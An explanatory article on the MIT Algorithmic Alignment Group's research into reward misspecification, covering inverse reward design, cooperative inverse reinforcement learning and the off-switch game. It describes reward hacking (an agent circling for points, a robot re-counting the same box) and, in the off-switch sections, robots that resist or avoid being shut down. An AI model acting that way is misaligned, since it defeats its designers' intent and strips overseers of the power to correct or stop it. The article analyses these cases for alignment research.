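# The MIT Algorithmic Alignment Group on Reward Specification and Misaligned Objectives

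## The group and the problem of stating a goal

The Algorithmic Alignment Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studies how to build AI systems that do what people want, even though people rarely manage to write down everything they want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science, leads the group, which is part of the Embodied Intelligence Group in MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL).

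Hadfield-Menell completed a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley in the summer of 2021 and joined the MIT faculty that July, according to MIT's *new faculty 2020* page, so the group can be no older than that. Three earlier papers founded its line of work. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) is about how a machine could infer the goal behind a written instruction. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such instructions with contracts that leave things out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), from the 2020 NeurIPS conference, proves when an incomplete goal ends in loss. All three papers list Berkeley affiliations, though Gillian Hadfield, co-author of the second, was at the University of Southern California. Credit for the papers belongs to those universities, not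 to the MIT group.

### A robot, some boxes and a vase

Much of this work uses an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A designer wants a robot to move boxes from one side of a room to the other and gives it a point for each box that arrives. The room is empty during training. Later, a vase of water stands on the path the robot has learned, and the robot knocks it over because walking around it takes longer and the robot loses no points for the collision.

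The scoring rule is a reward function, which gives a number to each situation or course of action. The system tries to make that number as large as possible. "One point per box" is the proxy reward, the function the robot actually has. The true reward, or true utility, is what the designer wants, written as if it were a complete reward function. It would give a point per box, subtract a lot for a broken vase, subtract something for a gouged wall, and cover a very long list of other outcomes. The true reward is a concept for discussing what the proxy misses, and nobody ever writes it out.

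Misspecification is any difference between the two functions that can change behaviour. In the empty room, both functions favoured the same path, so the designer could have watched the robot for a month without seeing a problem. The proxy is also incomplete, meaning it depends on only some of the attributes the person cares about. Adding a penalty for breaking vases would protect the vase, but Amodei and colleagues point out that a room holds many other things the robot could damage, such as electrical sockets and walls, and that a designer may have no feasible way to list them all.

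A broken vase is a negative side effect, meaning harm to something the proxy reward leaves out. In reward hacking, the system scores well on the proxy in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose. If the designer counted boxes with a sensor on the far side, a robot could raise the count by carrying the same box past the sensor repeatedly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an OpenAI system that, in a boat-racing game, spun in circles around targets that gave points and never finished the race. Overoptimization means pushing a proxy so far that the true reward falls while the proxy still rises. A robot that carries boxes faster may be more useful until it starts to crush their contents.

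Two more terms, "principal" and "agent," come from economics. The principal is the person or organization the system acts for, and the agent is whoever does the acting. A principal who writes the reward is usually called the "designer." An employer faces a similar problem with an employee, but employees have their own desires, which wages have to counteract, while a machine starts with none. If the principal could state the correct reward, a programmer could install it, so the misalignment comes from what the principal knows and the machine does not.

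### What a machine can learn from watching

Most of the papers model the problem as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of making one decision after another. It has a set of states (where the robot, the boxes and the vase are), a set of actions (step left, lift, put down), a rule for how likely each next state is given the current state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next, however the robot got there. A solution is a policy, which specifies what to do in each state, and the best policy yields the most reward on average over time.

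*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), the dissertation that ties this work together, separates the reward from everything else on that list. With enough data about a room, a robot can learn how the room behaves, but not whether anyone minds a broken vase. To learn that, it needs some assumption about how people's behaviour relates to their goals.

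Given such an assumption, the robot can calculate a posterior, which is the probability of each possible true reward given the evidence. Suppose the robot starts at even odds that its principal cares about the vase, and then sees her carry a box around it. A person who cares would do this nine times in ten, and an indifferent person three times in ten. The posterior probability that she cares is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%.

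### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning, an existing method for inferring rewards from behaviour, looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour the best available. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two flaws in using it to align a machine with a person. The first, which is easy to repair, is that the robot adopts the person's reward as its own. A robot that watches someone reach for coffee every morning should aim to get that person coffee, not want coffee itself. The second is that the method assumes the person goes about her tasks expertly while the robot watches, which is often a poor way to teach.

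Their alternative is a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human observes. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of $\theta$ and updates it as the human acts. Designers don't have to program teaching or learning as separate aims, because both raise the shared reward.

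A small example in the paper shows why an expert demonstration can teach a robot too little. A human and a robot make office supplies over two rounds. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes any two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.49$, the human slightly prefers staples. An expert who considers only her own round makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each would be worth 1. A robot that expects this kind of expert concludes only that $\theta$ is below one half, takes the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to her, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. She does better to give up the 0.02 and make one of each, so that the robot learns she is nearly indifferent. In the best joint solution she does this whenever $\theta$ lies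 between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas the pure expert does it only when $\theta$ is exactly one half.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested the idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. They compared expert demonstrations with demonstrations chosen to be informative, and measured how much reward the robot lost by not knowing the true function. Informative demonstrations reduced the loss from 11.3 to 0.2 when the reward had three features, and from 16.1 to 4.3 when it had ten. They also proved that the robot can act optimally by tracking only the current state and its posterior over $\theta$, which makes the game much easier to solve than cooperative games with hidden information usually are.

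That solution assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies in advance, and real people and machines mostly can't. In the dissertation, Hadfield-Menell works through a case where the human signals that an option paid off by repeating it, and that it failed by switching. A robot that takes a repeat to mean failure can do as badly as possible. A second weakness was that most early versions of these problems, now called assistance games, used small grids and had about ten possible reward parameters or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) moved to a Minecraft-like world with around $10^{400}$ possible reward parameters.

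### The off-switch game

A machine can't pursue its goal once it is switched off, so almost any fixed goal gives it a reason to prevent people from switching it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the reward could remove that reason. Their robot is considering one plan, such as taking the short route past the vase, which is worth some amount $U$ to the human. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can carry out the plan without asking, which yields $U$; switch itself off, which yields 0; or announce the plan and wait for the human to either allow it, which yields $U$, or switch the robot off, which yields 0.

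If she is rational, she lets the robot proceed only when $U$ is not negative, and waiting is therefore worth the average of $\max(U, 0)$. Without asking, the robot can do no better than the larger of the average of $U$ and zero. The basic result compares the two:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

So waiting never leaves the robot worse off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the human blocks the plan if it is bad. The robot gains from leaving the switch alone for the same reason that free information never hurts someone who uses it sensibly.

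All of this leans on the human's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write $\pi(U)$ for the probability that she lets the robot proceed, and define the incentive to wait as

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

If the human makes the wrong call with probability $e$, whether $U$ is positive or negative, waiting in the example is worth $6 - 10e$, which beats going ahead as long as she errs less than 40% of the time. If the robot is instead 95% sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9 and waiting is worth $9.5 - 10e$, so waiting is better only if she errs less than 5% of the time. A robot that is completely certain defers only to a human who never errs. The authors accept that a robot should sometimes refuse to defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

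For a robot whose probabilities for $U$ form a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they derive a more general version of this trade-off:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly the chance of permission rises as the plan gets better, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the gain from asking someone who is more likely to permit better plans, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the robot's expected loss if the switch went off at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) later dropped the bell curve and allowed any pattern of human error. It found that the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the chance that the plan is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the chance that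 the human judges correctly in each case.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. A robot with too little confidence in its estimates can't pick out which plans are worth proposing, and they found that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more as the number of possible plans grows. They acknowledge that their model is limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the reward. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

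*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises probably the most serious objection, that the robot has to be uncertain about the right things. In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error in the formula linking $\theta$ to reward. The faulty robot is properly unsure about $\theta$, but under its formula no value of $\theta$ makes stopping the better choice, so it ignores the order to shut down. The human loses 50 in one case out of twenty, an average loss of 2.5, and can never gain more than 2. Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown order makes the game worth playing again, until the robot finds a way to avoid the states where the human can give that order. The theorem assumes that the rest of the design is correct, although people want an off switch mainly in case it isn't.

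A human can also be perfectly rational and still not know enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with a piece of code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system she runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. A mismatch does little harm if the code is the older type, but can crash the computer if it is the newer type. If the assistant always asks before running the code, their average payoff is 1. If it runs the older type without asking and asks only about the newer type, the average is 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking her, although both want the same thing and neither makes a mistake. Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which giving the human more information leads the assistant to defer less.

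In both 2016 games, the machine treats a person's actions, such as making a staple or reaching for a switch, as evidence about a reward it cannot observe. Writing a reward function is also an action, so inverse reward design starts by treating the written function as evidence too. The work on contracts and incomplete objectives addresses the harder case, where what the person cares about is missing from what she wrote.

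## Inverse reward design: treating a written reward as evidence

A designer can notice mistakes in her reward function only in situations she has tried, but an ordinary planner treats the function as equally reliable everywhere. In an early abstract, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a car whose designer had clean roads in mind, and whose reward function makes it drive too fast on snow. In *Inverse Reward Design*, a later paper written at Berkeley, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that the robot treat the written function as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment she wrote it for.

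In the paper's main example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She trains a perception system to recognize grass and dirt, and defines the reward in terms of its output. After deployment, the robot comes to lava. The perception system wasn't trained on lava, so its classification is meaningless and the reward based on it is arbitrary. If that reward is high enough, the robot drives into the lava.

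### From reward design to its inverse

The starting point is the reward design problem, a formal description of the designer's job that Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto published in 2010. It has four parts:

- a true reward $r^*$, which the designer knows only implicitly;
- a world model $\tilde{M}$, which is a Markov decision process with the reward taken out, and which describes the training environment;
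- a set of proxy rewards that she could write;
- an agent model $\pi(\xi \mid \tilde{r}, \tilde{M})$, her prediction of which trajectory $\xi$ (a full course of states and actions) the robot will follow if she gives it the proxy $\tilde{r}$.

The designer's task is to pick the proxy reward that she predicts will lead to the best behaviour, as judged by the true reward. Singh and his co-authors studied robots with limited abilities, which can serve their owner better with a reward that differs from the owner's own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assumed that the designer is limited, so she tries to pick the best proxy but gets it only approximately right.

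Inverse reward design (IRD) reverses this. The robot is given the proxy, the training environment, the agent model and a space of possible true rewards, and must infer a posterior over that space. To link the proxy to the true reward, IRD assumes that designers are more likely to write a proxy the better the resulting behaviour in the training environment would score under their true reward. This doesn't require Alice's numbers to be right, and it implies nothing about how her proxy performs in other environments.

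Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Similarly, a robot can reason that if Alice had liked having it on the grass, she would probably have written a reward that sent it across the lawn. It can't draw a similar conclusion about lava, because the training environment had none, so nothing she could have written about lava would have changed what she observed.

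### The observation model

To turn the assumption into a formula, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues restrict themselves to linear rewards. Each trajectory has a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps and the number of grass cells it crosses, and a list of weights $w$ gives the worth of one unit of each feature. The reward for a trajectory is the sum $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. They write $\tilde{w}$ for the proxy's weights, $w^*$ for the true ones, and $\tilde{\phi}$ for the average features of the trajectories the robot would follow in training if it optimized the proxy. The probability that the designer writes a given proxy is then

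$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\right]\right) = \exp\!\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}\right)$$

The number $\beta$ represents how good the designer is at choosing proxies. At $\beta = 0$ she picks them at random, and as $\beta$ increases she more reliably picks one of the best.

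Suppose the training map offers two routes to the target, one of six steps over dirt and one of four steps that crosses a single grass cell. Each step costs 1. Before seeing the proxy, the robot considers grass weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. Alice's proxy then sends it the long way round, over the dirt. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that half of the proxies she could have written would send the robot each way, and that it always follows the better route under its proxy. If the true grass weight is $g$, the chance that she writes a proxy favouring dirt is

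$$\frac{e^{-6\beta}}{e^{-6\beta} + e^{\beta(-4+g)}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is almost 1 if she hates grass, 0.12 if she is indifferent, and about six in a million if she loves it. The posterior is therefore 89% for −10, 11% for 0 and practically nothing for +10. Indifference remains plausible because her proxy would then be only a small mistake that adds two steps. Setting $\beta = 0.1$ assumes that Alice is much less competent, and gives a posterior of 50%, 33% and 17% for the same three values.

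The denominator in that fraction does important work. In general, the posterior is

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde{Z}(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi})\, d\tilde{w}$$

where $P(w)$ is the prior, the probability of $w$ before seeing the proxy. The normalizing constant $\tilde{Z}(w)$ adds up how well every proxy Alice could have written would have served her if $w$ were her true reward. Without it, the posterior would favour any candidate that gives everything a high score. A candidate that adds 100 points to both routes makes the numerator enormous, although it is no better at explaining why she chose one route over the other. Dividing by $\tilde{Z}(w)$ cancels the 100 points.

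Computing $\tilde{Z}(w)$ is the hard part, because it is an integral over all possible proxies, and evaluating even one proxy means solving a planning problem to find out what the robot would do. One reviewer of the paper thought the integral should run over true rewards instead, and suspected a confusion at the paper's core until Hadfield-Menell and colleagues clarified the point. Bayes' rule does have a constant that integrates over true rewards, but it is the same for every candidate, so methods that only compare candidates can ignore it. Those methods still have to account for $\tilde{Z}(w)$, which differs from one candidate to the next.

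### Two approximations

The direct way around this is to draw a finite number $N$ of proxies $w_i$ at random, plan with each of them in the training environment, and record the resulting features $\phi_i$. The integral becomes a sum:

$$\hat{Z}(w) = \exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi_w) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi_i)$$

The extra term at the front uses $\phi_w$, the features the robot would produce by optimizing the candidate $w$ itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found by experiment that including it helped. A likely reason is that a random sample can miss the behaviour that suits $w$ best. The sum is then too small, and the candidate looks better supported than it is. (In the conference proceedings, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues printed this formula without the $\beta$ in its first term. The later version has it, and needs it, since otherwise the terms would be on different scales.)

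Their other approximation replaces the comparison among proxies with a comparison among trajectories:

$$Z(w) = \left(\int \exp(w^\top \phi(\xi))\, d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

The integral in the brackets is the normalizing constant from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the probability of an expert following a trajectory grows exponentially with its reward. One demonstration with features $\tilde{\phi}$ has a likelihood of $\exp(w^\top\tilde{\phi})$ divided by this integral, and multiplying $\beta$ such likelihoods together gives the approximate IRD formula. So the robot can optimize the proxy in the training environment, treat the resulting behavior as $\beta$ identical expert demonstrations, and run an existing maximum entropy method on them. The more the robot trusts Alice as a designer, the larger $\beta$ is.

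With either approximation, the proxy affects the posterior only through the behaviour it produces in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend this, since they argue that a proxy is only a statement about what behaviour is good in the training environment. But if Alice had written a weight of −1,000 for lava, or +1,000 for gold, and her training map contained neither, the posterior would be the same as if she had written zero. This is odd, because a designer who adds an explicit warning about something she can't test would probably expect the robot to act on it.

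### Planning for the worst case

The robot still needs a rule for choosing a route given the posterior. Suppose the deployed robot faces a choice like the one before, except that the cell on the four-step route is now lava. Lava never appeared in training, so weights of −10, 0 and +10 for it are still equally likely. The detour still takes six steps.

| Route | Lava at −10 | Lava at 0 | Lava at +10 | Average | Worst case |
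|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, one on lava | −14 | −4 | +6 | −4 | −14 |
| Six-step detour | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A literal planner, using a proxy with no lava penalty, scores crossing the lava at −4 and the detour at −6, so it crosses. A planner that maximizes the average reward also crosses. For linear rewards, averaging over the posterior is the same as planning with the average weight, which is zero for lava here, so representing the uncertainty doesn't change the plan. A planner that considers the worst case scores crossing at −14 and the detour at −6, so it takes the detour.

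If the short route contains an unfamiliar pot of gold instead of lava, the robot makes the same calculation and walks around the gold, even if its true weight is +10 and the detour leaves Alice 12 points worse off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify this as a limitation of risk-averse planning. Adjusting the planner can't fix it, because the robot has the same information in both cases.

The robot has only its prior to go on for anything absent from training, such as lava, so the prior alone determines how long a detour it will accept. With −10 as the worst possible weight, it will walk up to 13 steps to avoid one lava cell. If the prior also included −100, it would walk up to 103. Averaging would also have protected the robot if the prior had been more pessimistic, since the detour is the better choice whenever the average lava weight is below −2. A reviewer asked Hadfield-Menell and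 colleagues where the prior should come from, while acknowledging that there would be no universal answer.

In practice, the robot samples a finite set of weights from the posterior and takes the worst. With ten samples from the three lava weights, there is a 1.7% chance that none is −10. In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell connects this to value-at-risk, a finance measure based on a low percentile of possible outcomes. When the possible values form a continuous range, the lowest of 19 samples falls on average at the 5th percentile, so more samples make the robot more cautious.

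The robot can score each whole trajectory under every sampled set of weights and keep the lowest total, or it can take the minimum separately at each time step. The second method is more pessimistic because a different set of weights can apply at each step. Suppose only two candidate sets of weights remain, one with lava at −10 and swamp at +10, the other with the signs reversed. Ignoring step costs, a route that crosses one cell of each totals zero under both candidates, so the whole-trajectory method doesn't penalize the route. Taking the minimum at each step gives the same route a total of −20.

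Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the step-by-step version was substantially more robust, and this choice affected their results more than any other planning decision. They suspect this is because the whole-trajectory version needs a single sample to contain the worst weight for every unfamiliar terrain, whereas the step-by-step version can take each worst weight from a different sample. With three unfamiliar terrains, three equally likely weights for each and 20 samples, there is about a 53% chance that at least one sample has all three worst weights, but a 99.9% chance that each worst weight appears in some sample.

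### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Adding a constant to every trajectory's features can change the plan that worst-case planning chooses, a flaw that planning on averages does not have. The constant changes no preference under any given weights, because every trajectory's score changes by the same amount. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a shift in the training environment also leaves the posterior unchanged. But the change in score differs between candidate weights, and worst-case planning compares scores across candidates.

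In the lava example, suppose a programmer counts steps relative to a baseline of 50 and lava cells relative to a baseline of 5. Every route gains 100 points under the candidate with lava at −10 and 50 under the neutral candidate. Under the candidate with lava at +10, the two adjustments cancel and scores don't change. Across the three candidates, the lava route now scores 86, 46 and 6, and the detour scores 94, 44 and −6. The lava route has the better worst case, 6 against −6, so the robot walks into the lava because of the programmer's choice of baselines.

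The repair is to subtract from each candidate's score the value $c_i$ that the same candidate gives to some fixed point of comparison:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_i \left( w_i^\top \phi(\xi) - c_i \right)$$

Hadfield-Menell explains that perfect inference would make this unnecessary, because the arbitrary differences in level would cancel across the whole posterior. They usually don't cancel in a finite sample.

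Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The first is the robot's starting state, which then scores zero under every candidate. A robot that is very unsure of its rewards will tend to stay where it is. The second is the behaviour from training, $\tilde{\phi}$, which makes the robot default to what it would have done in training. If the training behaviour was a six-step walk over dirt, the lava route in the example scores −8, +2 and +12 relative to it, while the detour scores zero under every candidate. The robot then takes the detour however the programmer counts steps. The third is the logarithm of the integral of $\exp(w_i^\top\phi(\xi))$ over all trajectories. It measures roughly how much reward is available under each candidate, so a trajectory does well if it compares favourably with the alternatives.

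Training behaviour worked best in their tests. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which usually made it possible to find a trajectory like the ones from training. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

The choice of reference point can decide whether the robot crosses the lava. With only the two routes available, the third reference point gives the lava route a worst score of about −8 and the detour about −12, so the robot crosses. The detour scores lower because avoiding lava forgoes 12 points if lava is really worth +10.

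Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, build a general theory on this kind of comparison. They consider every reward consistent with the evidence, without assigning probabilities. For planning problems, they measure a policy's loss under each reward as the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's return, and choose the policy whose largest loss is smallest. In the example, the largest loss is 8 for the lava route and 12 for the detour. A robot that chooses randomly between them, taking the lava route 60% of the time, can reduce the largest average loss to 4.8. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest achievable value the uninformativeness of the evidence for the task. If it is more than the designer can tolerate, no policy is safe enough, and she has to supply more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

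Measuring loss this way treats missing gold as seriously as crossing lava, which is reasonable if the surface is equally likely to be either. But most people would guess that an unfamiliar glowing surface is more likely to be harmful than valuable. If the most favourable lava weight were +2 instead of +10, the largest loss from the detour would fall to 4, and Lazzati and Metelli's rule would favour the detour too.

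### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. Test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The map generator tended to group cells of the same terrain into patches. The researchers compared a robot that optimized the proxy literally with robots that used IRD and worst-case planning, one for each approximation of the normalizing constant. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

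In the side-effect condition, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. This made the problem much easier, because the robot could tell that lava was new and only had to recognize that the proxy's weight on it was untested.

The reward-hacking condition used two sensors, each with its own indicators for dirt, grass and target. The sensors always agreed in training, but on the test maps one read lava as a target and the other read it as grass. In the dissertation, Hadfield-Menell describes a proxy that refers only to the sensor that reads lava as a target. A robot that follows this proxy literally heads for the lava whenever it is closer than the real target. But the proxy would have produced the same training behaviour if Alice had put her weights on the other sensor, so IRD assigns both versions equal probability. If a target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, the lava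 cell is worth −0.2 in the worse case, while a real target is worth 1 by both sensors, so a robot that plans for the worse case goes to the real target. Points and winning in the boat race are related in the same way as the two sensors, since they go together until the system finds a situation in which it can score points without winning.

In the other two conditions, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell instead of terrain indicators. The numbers were drawn from a bell-shaped distribution whose centre and spread depended on the terrain. The designer wanted +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had forgotten that lava might exist. In the raw-observation version, the experimenters sampled 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains and fitted a linear function from the 50 numbers to those rewards. In the classifier version, they trained a classifier to label each cell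 as dirt, grass or target, and assigned the rewards to the labels.

IRD reduced the share of runs that entered lava in both the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions. The pattern was much the same with raw observations, even though the robot had no lava indicator. Many different sets of 50 weights fit the training behaviour about equally well but give different scores to inputs unlike those in training. Some give lava a low score, and worst-case planning uses those low scores, which steers the robot away from lava.

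The classifier version was much harder for every method. The classifier has to give lava one of its three familiar labels, and the literal robot can fail if even one lava cell is labelled a target. If a map had five lava cells and the classifier mistook each for a target one time in five, the chance of at least one false target would be 67%. IRD has a different problem. It learns from behaviour planned on the labels, but it has to explain that behaviour with a linear reward on the raw numbers, and the labels are not a linear function of those numbers. It therefore has to find weights that reproduce the behaviour at all, as well as work out how uncertain they are. Finding those weights is far easier in the version with raw observations.

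The published results are a bar chart without printed values, so the direction of these effects is clearer than their size. A reviewer asked what the error bars stood for, and the published caption doesn't explain them. The chart also measures only how well the robots avoided lava, so a robot that never moved would score perfectly. The paper doesn't report how often the robots reached the target or how much true reward they earned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their planning method by comparing six combinations (two ways of taking the minimum and three reference points) on two of the four conditions in the main experiment, the side-effect and reward-hacking versions of Lavaland.

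The more basic gap is that no human designer took part. In the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions, the experimenters drew the proxy at random. The experiments therefore support the claim that the inference and the planner work as intended if designers behave as assumed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left testing that assumption to future studies with human subjects.

### Where the method breaks down

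Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that IRD can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some probability to a reward close to the true one. Their example is a version of Lavaland that encodes each terrain by its colour, as amounts of red, green and blue. They don't work it through, but the colours in their illustrations show how badly IRD could fail. Targets are yellow, grass is green and lava is red, and on a screen, pure yellow is pure red plus pure green. Under any linear reward, a target must then be worth exactly as much as lava and grass together. If a target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, lava has to be worth 1.2. Every candidate reward that fits those two values gives lava the same value, so a cautious planner has no uncertainty to act on, and the robot heads for the lava rather than the target.

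This seems to me the most serious of the limits, because a robot in this position has no sign that anything is wrong.

 

The error model is also weak because it treats a designer's mistakes as random and unrelated, so that a bad proxy is unlikely and a very bad one extremely unlikely. Real mistakes often have a common cause. If a bug in Alice's simulator makes grass look slower to cross than it is, every proxy she writes will steer the robot around the grass, and the robot will conclude that she dislikes it. More proxies from her would strengthen that wrong conclusion. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which combines proxies written for several environments, assumes that each is independent of the others given the true reward, so if one proxy favours the wrong conclusion by three to one, five with the same mistake favour it by 243 to one.

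IRD also requires a lot of computation. Scoring 1,000 candidate rewards against 1,000 sampled proxies means solving about 2,000 planning problems, one for each candidate and one for each proxy. That is manageable on a small grid, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call planning a bottleneck and suggest approximate planners for more complex environments. The robot also needs a model of the training environment to plan in, which is easy to supply when the environment is a simulator and much harder when the designer only imagined it.

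More recent work drops the model of the designer and keeps the worst case. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy, meaning some existing way of behaving, and assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ over the situations that this policy visits. They then train a new policy against the worst reward that fits the assumption. With the proxy rescaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one under the reference policy, this amounts to maximizing

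$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde{R}] \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde{R}]^2}$$

Here $\tilde{R}$ is the proxy, and $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's pattern of visits differs from the reference policy's. The correlation $r$ plays a similar role to $\beta$. At $r = 0.9$ the penalty has about half the weight of the proxy reward, and at $r = 0.3$ more than three times the weight. Across five environments, Liu and colleagues' method had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that optimizes the proxy with a simpler penalty for departing from the reference policy.

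Lava is as much of a problem here as it was in 2017. The correlation places no limit on the true reward where the reference policy never goes, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad, and an agent planning for it would accept a detour of any length to avoid lava. Liu and colleagues' guarantee of improvement covers only policies that stay within familiar situations. They also offer a version that assumes the reward is linear in known features. This limits the worst case and lets people see which features it depends on, but it relies on the same assumption that caused trouble with the colours.

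Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the posterior to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up this idea. In the lava example, one answer from Alice would tell the robot whether the short route is worth −14 or +6, which it can't learn by planning more carefully.

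## Getting more evidence from the designer

A designer usually revises a reward function several times, watching what the robot does, changing a weight, and trying again when the change causes a problem elsewhere. IRD uses only the final version, which gives little evidence of how she would rank the behaviour she rejected and none about terrain she never saw. Later methods get more evidence by giving the designer a different task. The first two come from Berkeley, with Hadfield-Menell as a co-author.

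### One reward per environment

Ellis Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan took on the tuning problem in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. Their designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and each reward has to work only there. The method then infers a common reward by multiplying the evidence:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}_{1:N}, \tilde{M}_{1:N}) \;\propto\; P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde{w}_i \mid w, \tilde{M}_i)$$

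Each factor is the IRD observation model for one environment, so a proxy is evidence only through the behaviour it produces. Suppose each step has a reward of −1. On Alice's first map, crossing a grass cell saves two steps, and her reward sends the robot around it. If she judges well, the true grass weight is below −2. On her second map, crossing saves six steps and her reward sends the robot across, so the weight is above −6. She might have written −100 on the first map and −1 on the second, since both produce the behaviour she wants. Their average, −50.5, would send the robot on the long detour on the second map. Inferring from behaviour gives a range of −6 to −2, and any weight in that range produces the behaviour she wants on both maps.

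Ratner and colleagues compared writing a separate reward for each environment with the usual process, where a single reward has to work in all of them. In one study, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set reward weights for five grid worlds. In another, 60 people set weights for a simulated seven-joint robot arm, based on its distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Everyone tried both processes. Averaged over the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and scored 84.6% higher for ease of use. It also led to 69.8% less regret in environments the participants hadn't designed for, where regret is the true reward lost relative to the best possible behaviour. In the grid worlds, the average ease rating was 5.49 for separate rewards and 2.35 for a single reward.

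Some of that gain might have come from the inference rather than from dividing up the work. To check, the researchers also applied IRD to the single reward that people had written for all five environments. This reduced regret, but separate rewards still did significantly better.

Follow-up studies in grid worlds found limits to the advantage of separate rewards. With five terrains in total, separate rewards helped most when each environment contained three or four of them. When every environment contains all five, the designer still has to balance them all at once, and with only two the trade-off is trivial. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. The choice of environments also involves a trade-off. When many different rewards produce the right behaviour in an environment, it is easy to design for, but a reward written there does less to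 narrow down the true one.

In all of these studies, participants saw the trajectory they were supposed to produce. Real designers also have to decide what they want, and the studies didn't measure how much dividing the work helps with that.

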